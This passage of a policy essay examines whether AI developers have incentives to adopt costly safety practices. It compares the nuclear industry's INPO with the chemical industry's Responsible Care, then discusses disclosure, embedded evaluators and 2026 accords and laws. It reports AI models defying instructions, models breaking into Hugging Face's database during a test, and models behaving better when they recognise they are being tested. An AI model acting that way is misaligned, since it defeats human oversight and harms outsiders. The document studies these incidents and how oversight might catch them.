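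Google also loses less than the full price when a customer switches from Gemini to Claude through Google Cloud, because it still earns part of what the customer pays. If that share were 30%, Google would lose about 30% less revenue than if the customer bought Claude elsewhere.

Diversified companies, however, have not clearly shown more restraint than start-ups. SaferAI graded the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon well below those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The longest publicly known pauses of 2026 also came from Anthropic and OpenAI, though both had embarrassing incidents to respond to, and Google may have paused work without telling anyone. Wealth alone doesn't explain the difference between start-ups either, since xAI scored lower still despite having one of the world's richest founders. Founders' beliefs may matter more than what the company can afford.

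Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about 70 times the revenue that the six-week delay in the example would defer, so the company depends less on the few large investors who might have financed its next round. But investors' reaction to any delay now shows immediately in its share price. Employees who own shares can see what caution costs them, which may weaken the staff pressure that helps some hidden practices spread.

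Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. That risk, along with the risk to its reputation, should discourage the company from advertising safeguards it doesn't use. But its lawyers may instead protect it by making its promises vaguer.

Anthropic announced its costly training delay soon after its stock market debut, so being listed did not prevent the delay. Delaying was easy then because the company had new money in the bank and had not yet seen how shareholders would react to a bad quarter. A delay announced when the company was short of cash and behind its rivals would be much better evidence of whether a listed developer can afford restraint.

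## When one company's accident harms the whole industry

A developer that thinks it can't show much restraint itself may still want its rivals to be careful, because their accidents can hurt it too. If customers and regulators can't tell which companies are safe, they may respond to one company's accident by avoiding or restricting all of them, so the companies share a reputational fate.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 paper by the management researchers Barnett and King, collects examples from several industries. Contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, not just those from the companies responsible. A recall by one drug company cost a group of 50 rivals about 1% of their share value. When American officials couldn't work out which companies had contributed to old toxic waste dumps, they charged every chemical producer a fee for the clean-up.

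Sharing the harm from an accident isn't enough to make developers careful. Suppose an accident at any of five developers would cost each of them 100, and each can spend 4 to cut its own chance of an accident by two percentage points. Doing so would save that developer only 2 on average, so it doesn't spend the money, even though it would also save each of the other four 2. If all five spent the money, each would save 10, for a net gain of 6. But a developer would gain 8 if only the other four spent it.

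*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding and two other problems for an industry that tries to police itself. The others are adverse selection, in which careless companies join a safety scheme to hide among careful ones, and moral hazard, in which companies join and then make less effort than they promised.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

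In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The share prices of electric utilities fell as a group, and Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since. The operators of American nuclear plants responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book about the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this remark. The book describes a transformation in how the plants were run and treats INPO as a surprising success.

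INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant. It grades each plant and shows the chief executives at a private meeting how their plants compare. An executive may find it harder to explain a bad grade to people who run the same kind of plant than to dismiss criticism from an activist.

Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators partly insure each other, so if an accident causes more damage than one plant's own insurance covers, all of them contribute. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and harshly criticizes the government's regulator, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership mandatory in practice for most plants.

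INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that it had twice passed an assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to involve the NRC, because operators knew it could close their plants.

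The NRC was not especially strict on its own. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 nuclear plants, some for problems the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. If POGO was right, INPO may have done some of the work the NRC neglected, or the industry may have been less safe than its admirers thought.

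INPO's own contribution is hard to measure. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members, and serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a few decades without one don't prove much.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The chemical industry is a better test, because many companies stayed out of its programme. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Insurers became reluctant to cover even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control, and by the late 1980s the chemical industry was one of them.

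In October 1989, the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care. All its members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not say how much any company had to achieve. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

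King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American factories must report to the government each year. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

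Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in the same branch were also more likely to join, as one would expect from adverse selection. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are more confident that the programme failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed it.

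Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, so a simple comparison could make it look responsible for pollution that its members would have caused anyway. To avoid this, the study used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies only on differences in membership unrelated to a plant's own pollution. It also found no benefit. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), the study found that members' plants had higher emissions than other plants in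 the programme's early years.

Barnett and King instead asked whether the programme protected the industry's reputation. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had killed or injured somebody. They left out Bhopal as too extreme. Then they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all, moved from their expected level in the five days after each accident.

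| Period | Average loss in share value for other companies in the same branch |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Members' pollution fell no faster than anyone else's, yet accidents stopped hurting the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly by improving communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped each other respond to emergencies, so an accident came as less of a shock. The researchers did not measure this communication directly, and something else may have changed around 1989, although they found no clear sign that investors were forgetting Bhopal.

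This result is worrying for anyone who hopes AI will be safer because one developer's accident harms the whole industry. An industry body can meet its members' needs by calming the public, and members then have less reason to spend money on reducing the danger itself. This is a form of decoupling in which a whole industry is rewarded for having a policy.

Serious workplace accidents may be a fairer test than pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied them in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and their findings are more favourable to Responsible Care. An explosion harms the company's own plant and staff, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A programme that passes on good advice can therefore reduce accidents even if it can't force companies to follow it. Similarly, AI developers have done most to protect their model weights from the thieves who would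 cost them money.

The chemical industry later added outside checks. In 2002 it responded to the research by saying it had replaced its codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade association now has outside auditors examine nearly 1,200 facilities, according to American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). But Vidovic and colleagues found that third-party certification, which began in 2005, did not significantly change how fast members' emissions fell relative to other plants'. An audit can confirm that a company follows its management system without requiring that system to achieve much.

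### What separated the two industries, and where AI fits

King and Lenox suggest that INPO succeeded because it covered fewer companies, regulation had partly shielded those companies from competition, and the NRC could punish any that shirked. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the more effective programmes in other industries tend to have impartial evaluation and face a threat from the government or campaigners.

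| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Dozens of utilities | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 joined | About five leading American developers, plus several Chinese ones |
| Little competition for customers | Yes | No | No |
| Inspection by outsiders | Every plant | None at first | By invitation, at some developers |
| Sanctions | Insurance, referral to the regulator | Expulsion, in theory | None that developers impose on each other |
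| Regulator in reserve | Can close a plant | Did not enforce the codes | Modest state fines, occasional federal orders |

AI's most favorable feature in this comparison seems to be its small number of leading companies. Their five chief executives are few enough to meet together, and each could lose a great deal from a rival's accident. But developers outside this group matter more than they did for nuclear power. Anyone in Ohio can download an open-weight model from China, whereas a utility abroad could not sell electricity there from an unsafe reactor.

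The biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. A utility in Pennsylvania could teach one in Illinois to run its reactor better without losing customers, so D in the earlier inequality was close to zero, as was the commercial cost of letting the other utility's engineers inspect its plant. AI developers sell to the same customers, and a rival's engineer who inspects how a company monitors its training will learn something about how it trains its models. Developers could still share some things fairly safely, such as warnings about flaws in software they all use.

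Inspection is also harder in AI than in nuclear power. An experienced reactor operator knows what a well-run plant looks like, but nobody has decades of experience running AI agents safely. The closest the AI industry has come to INPO's peer inspections was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. They examined only finished products, whereas INPO's teams visit the plant itself.

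AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' mutual insurance, although a law could create one. Suppose five developers had to split equally any damage beyond the responsible company's own insurance. An accident that exceeded that insurance by $10 billion would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would have a financial reason to find out how careful the other four were and to insist on inspections. Each would also have a reason to keep reckless companies out of the pool, though exclusion would work as a penalty only if the law barred uninsured companies from operating. The pool would work only with inspections, because sharing the bill reduces what a careless company pays for its own accidents.

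AI developers face something like the threat of government intervention that nuclear operators faced. The federal order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had much the same effect as closing a reactor. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' own assessments, and operators knew roughly what would make it intervene. The June order was an export-control measure, not part of a safety regime. If companies can't predict when the government will intervene, they may become cautious about publicity as well as about danger.

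An AI industry body formed under these conditions would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in 1990 more than the nuclear industry's INPO. It would have fewer members to coordinate, but no shared inspectors and no way to punish a member that ignored the rules.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI made two disclosures a day apart in July 2026. The first was about the internal model that had published its own test results against instructions. The second was about the attack on Hugging Face, in which models broke into Hugging Face's database during a test it had no part in. Adler, who described the adoption problem, told Transformer that the attack was like a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

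OpenAI may not have had to tell the public about either incident. Mackenzie Arnold, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks the Hugging Face attack would not count as a reportable incident under California's SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. OpenAI appears to have waited at least ten weeks to disclose the first incident. In the meantime it celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. A company that decides when to report can delay bad news past an awkward moment, but its rivals then lose weeks they could have spent checking their own systems for the same fault.

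Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month, so the public could hardly blame one unusually careless company. Shared fate should be strongest in this situation, and the companies did make some burdensome changes. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that withdrawing the misbehaving model from internal use slowed the company's work. OpenAI also introduced stricter security rules and expensive monitoring. Both companies paused some training and agreed to admit outside evaluators.

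Other expensive practices changed much less. In December, weight security at OpenAI and Anthropic was reportedly still at or just below SL3, although Anthropic was working to improve its own. Both companies kept releasing new models, and developers still decided what to report about their own accidents and when.

Ordinary self-interest explains the pattern about as well as shared fate does. OpenAI and Anthropic made the largest known changes, and both had had accidents of their own. If shared fate were the cause, companies that had not admitted to an accident should have made changes too. There is a little evidence of this, since Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns and Google limited the first release of its most capable model. But Google was already restricting a hacking model in July, and either company could have been responding to what it found in its own tests.

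### A proposed standards body

In the clearest attempt at collective action, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were by mid-September discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites CNN. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The talks began before alarm over AI safety grew in September, so that month's events can't have started them.

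FINRA is a more promising template than Responsible Care because it has sanctions. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine members or bar people from the business. A body with similar powers over AI would need a law. Without that law, a developer could release a model even after the body had tested it and found it dangerous. Antitrust law would make it risky for the other members to punish that developer together, a problem that also limited the chemical association.

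Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders when a model fails a test, and a duty to fix what testers find. Without these, she fears the tests could become "a checkbox exercise". Something similar seems to have happened when the chemical industry added audits.

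Elon Musk suggested something closer to INPO's peer inspections. He called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. This would include some of the developers that the American talks left out. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong competitive incentive to look for them, but that incentive might also lead them to exaggerate what they find. With early access to an unreleased model, they would also learn how far ahead its developer is.

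OpenAI meanwhile backed a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. A company that has already accepted a burden has an interest in making its rivals accept it too, and in this case the public shares that interest. But the Trump administration had made clear that it did not see the risks as the industry did, which made it less likely that a regulator would back any private body.

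### The advantage of being the safe exception

Shared fate and a race to the top work against each other. One company's accident harms the others because outsiders can't tell the companies apart, but a developer gains from being safer than its rivals only if outsiders notice the difference.

Suppose outsiders in the earlier example learn to tell the five developers apart. An accident now costs the company responsible 300, while each rival wins new customers worth 20. Cutting its own risk by two percentage points saves a developer 6 on average, so it spends the 4 needed to do so, even without an agreement. But it no longer wants its rivals to be careful, because it profits from their accidents. It has little reason to warn them about a fault or to pay for a body that inspects them.

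A company whose competitor has an accident may prefer to advertise how the two differ. Anthropic gained users from such a contrast after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Customers could judge that deal easily because it was a deliberate choice that only one of the two companies had made. But when an accident happens during a test, customers can't tell whether the other company was more careful or only luckier.

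Evidence from other industries suggests that rivals of a company in trouble often lose more from suspicion than they gain in customers. Barnett and King cite a study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Their own figures for chemical companies show that rivals had a net loss after accidents between the Bhopal disaster and the start of the Responsible Care program, even counting any business they picked up.

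Joining Responsible Care did not help a company stand out either. Barnett and King found that members suffered as much as non-members when another company had an accident. Investors apparently did not treat membership as proof of safety, and they had little reason to, since any company could join and grade itself. King and Lenox add that a common code can act as a smokescreen by making companies look alike when they would otherwise have responded to criticism in different ways. A weak AI standards body could have the same effect by certifying developers regardless of how careful they are.

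The incidents of July 2026 made it harder for either OpenAI or Anthropic to present itself as safer than its rivals, which may be one reason their leaders were willing to discuss common rules by September. That willingness could fade if one developer goes a year without an incident while its rivals have several. It would then gain more from publicizing its record than from helping them, especially if an independent inspector could confirm the difference.

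## Making hidden practices visible to outsiders

A developer that is safer than its rivals should want to prove it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can prove how good their products are, those with good products will do so, and buyers will assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points for how well they protect their model weights. If none publishes its score, customers assume each scored the average, 50. The best developer gains by publishing its 90, and the average for the other four falls to 40. The developer with 70 then gains by publishing, which lowers the average for the remaining three to 30. The developers with 50 and 30 follow for the same reason, and customers can work out that the last one scored 10. Economists call this unravelling.

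This unravelling hasn't happened among AI developers because several of the argument's assumptions fail. One is that a developer loses nothing by providing proof, but describing its defences precisely also helps attackers. If publishing loses a developer 25 points in the example, those with 90 and 70 still publish. The one with 50 would get 25 by publishing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it apart from the two worst developers.

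Customers also have to know that the information exists. From outside, a developer that never tested whether its model deceives people looks the same as one that ran the test and hid the result, so a developer may prefer not to test. Customers also have to care about the result, and the shareholders who rewarded empty pay plans apparently didn't. Finally, buyers and sellers need a common scale, but there is no agreed score for how likely a model is to work against its developer.

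### Reports, ratings and employees

Developers' own reports are the least revealing source, because the company chooses what to measure and publish. System cards often include test results with few details of how the company got them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further by also covering the company's defences, but Anthropic redacts parts of them, including caveats about its security controls.

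In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents of models misbehaving, OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting such incidents. Outside auditors would help with the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI welcomed such efforts but objected that they depend on the companies' goodwill (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

Outside ratings help people who will never read a system card. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who gave no company more than a C+ in summer 2026, have drawn some of their evidence from the companies. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes a questionnaire asking developers whether they had commissioned outside tests before a release, who ran them and which dangers they covered. OpenAI answered that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested o3, including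 early versions. Anyone can check such an answer with the testers, but a list of names doesn't show how long the testers had or what OpenAI refused them. Ratings mainly draw attention to companies' practices, and reviewers can't verify those they have no way to inspect.

Employees can see much more of a developer's practices than outsiders can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares laws and proposals, most of which protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act does not. These protections matter most when employees can't predict the consequences of speaking up. In October, three former OpenAI employees published a letter responding to allegations about why the company had fired them. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing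 of safety team members*, says the dispute involved staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders have little chance of judging who is right in a dispute like this. Either way, colleagues may become more cautious after seeing people who did sensitive safety work lose their jobs. A whistleblower can report only what they noticed and recognised as wrong, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a company follows its policies.

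### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Outsiders tested GPT-5 on hacking, deception, working independently for long periods and planning laboratory experiments. Such tests reduce a developer's control over the results, but the developer still controls the schedule.

OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The shortfall is public because evaluators who adopt the standard disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group,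 told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Even with more time to test the finished model, outside testers would miss some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testers can't learn this by questioning the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

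METR has tried assessing whole companies. Developers that participated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of upcoming releases. It wrote a private report for each participant, and participants then decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report. Readers therefore got an outsider's judgment but couldn't see all the evidence behind it.

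### The pledge of September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can, in principle, look for problems nobody thought to tell outsiders about. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) made admitting such evaluators the first step of his plan to slow AI development. Rubio-Licht reported that he wanted them to have "employee-like access" so they could check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

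Within days, Anthropic announced its first partner, the large consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators would have the employee-like access Amodei had described. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so an unflattering report could harm a product that Accenture helps sell. The two companies' press releases did not address this conflict of interest.

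By the end of November, Anthropic was already working with evaluators with access inside the company, according to the Greek magazine InfoCom. Anthropic seems to have kept its promise to let evaluators in, but most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and its partner. A published finding that embarrassed Anthropic would be more convincing evidence.

OpenAI took nine weeks to name its evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in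 which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, has the least independent role. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

Apollo Research and Transluce published their terms in some detail.

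| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and training data, monitoring records, approved staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
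| If OpenAI refuses something | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions | Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

The gap between promise and delivery is widest on evaluators' access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

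Apollo's contact with staff is limited too. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Embedding evaluators is therefore a poor substitute for whistleblower protection, because a worried employee can't speak to them privately. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

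The limits on publication matter most for internal models. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish what it finds. Under Transluce's terms, the public would not learn of a discovery about an internal model like those that attacked Hugging Face. The discovery would reach OpenAI's executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

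### Critics and the case for a pilot

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages might reveal which risks worry employees and which rules they ignore.

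OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It also has ordinary reasons to protect its internal messages, which presumably contain customer information and research ideas valuable to rivals. If evaluators could read everything, staff might stop writing down their doubts. None of this explains why Altman promised employee-like access.

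The best argument for the pilot is that it gives reviewers much more time than they had in earlier reviews. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers each spent six days at OpenAI, for a total of 18 working days. Apollo's six evaluators will have around 500 working days over four months. The earlier team had so much material to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or missing important details. With more time, Apollo's evaluators can check more of the evidence themselves.

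A pilot can also lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. Zvi criticised the agreements but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily.

The right to report a developer's refusals may prove to be the most valuable term. In the disclosure argument, silence counts against a seller only if buyers know that it had something to disclose. Outsiders normally can't tell that a developer has withheld anything, but they could if, for example, Transluce reported that OpenAI had declined its request for a set of training records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its version of this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

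A dispute about access broke out within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. That part was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with its transcripts, its monitoring systems and contact with staff. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more.

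Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the dispute was over a broken agreement or a hard negotiation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers expect OpenAI's limits on access to leave Apollo without a definite conclusion. An inconclusive result would be awkward for OpenAI, though perhaps less so than a bad one.

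The embedded-evaluator pledge spread from one company to another almost immediately, but the practice followed more slowly and in a weaker form. This is what one would expect if announcements are easy to make and visible, while the details are burdensome and hard for outsiders to track. If Google or Meta now adopts embedded evaluators, it can copy OpenAI's terms and still claim to have matched its rivals.

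### Accords and laws

OpenAI faced pressure from government as well as from competition. In the White House Accord, signed at the end of September, six companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. OpenAI wrote that its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general, who sued the company on the day of the announcement, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

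State laws have mostly left outside evaluation optional, as CSIS's comparison shows.

| Law or agreement | Are outside evaluations compulsory? |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | No, the companies promised them voluntarily |
| California's SB 53 | No, but a developer must disclose whether it used them |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, with a similar disclosure rule |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes |
| Michigan's HB 4668 | Yes, but it was far from approval in mid-2026 |
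| European Union's AI Act | No |

California's legislators added an evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators did the same with the RAISE Act after fierce opposition to its first version. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were generally modest and resembled what the industry already did. So legislators made published frameworks compulsory after the leading developers had already copied them from each other, but, except in Illinois, they found it much harder to impose a practice that developers hadn't adopted.

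The disclosure rule in SB 53 is weak but useful. A developer that used no outside evaluator must disclose that, so customers no longer have to guess. But a developer that gave an evaluator four days can truthfully say it used one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

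Europe's code of practice goes further than the AI Act. Developers that sign the code agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter, since NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

A federal law could fill some of the gaps. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI backs, would require embedded evaluators. Amodei's November proposals include a similar requirement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development wasn't enough. He wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

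In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. "These people are not 12-year-olds," a White House official told Curi in defense of leaving the matter to the companies.

### Evaluators' independence and the science of testing

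Most people who can evaluate frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models, but it acknowledges that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

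One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who first announced the idea behind safety frameworks. METR says Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. Even so, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

The alternatives also have problems. Accenture is outside the small field of AI safety research, but it has a commercial relationship with Anthropic. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed. A public levy on developers could pay evaluators without letting each company choose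 its own, but it wouldn't create more experts.

Independent experts would still have to work with immature testing methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says tests become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can affect the result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how the models behave when they think nobody is watching.

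The tests have some value. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, which is important to know. But until the methods improve, an auditor may confirm that a developer followed its procedures without knowing whether the procedures work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or refute. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly follows this design. Two of the agreement's four claims are that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Specific claims make failure easier to recognise, but they also let the developer influence which questions the evaluator asks.

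### What visibility leaves unchanged

Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's training did encourage models to undermine their developers, and that OpenAI needs two months to fix it. For the model in the earlier examples, which adds $10 billion a year in revenue, the delay would defer about $1.7 billion. Apollo's report would give OpenAI more reason to act, because customers, employees and regulators would know about the problem, but rivals could still take OpenAI's customers during the delay. In the adoption condition, an evaluator can raise v almost to 1 without changing D.

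Unfavourable findings can still change a developer's decisions if the fix is cheap or the scandal is large. If the fix is expensive, somebody needs the power to require it. Rubio-Licht argues that a developer that fails an evaluation should have to either make the model safe or not release it. No evaluator in OpenAI's programme has the power to require this, and the Accord doesn't grant it. In Gan's model, developers speed up when audits make them safer, which is another reason for caution.

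The current agreements also aren't designed to give rivals the quick warnings that would help them slow down together. Apollo will publish its findings in two reports, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions, which is too late for a rival deciding this week whether to stay paused. An evaluator could provide quick warnings through a much simpler duty, such as confirming every few days that a paused training run is still paused. The developer would have to let the evaluator tell competitors, and the competitors would have to accept the same check.
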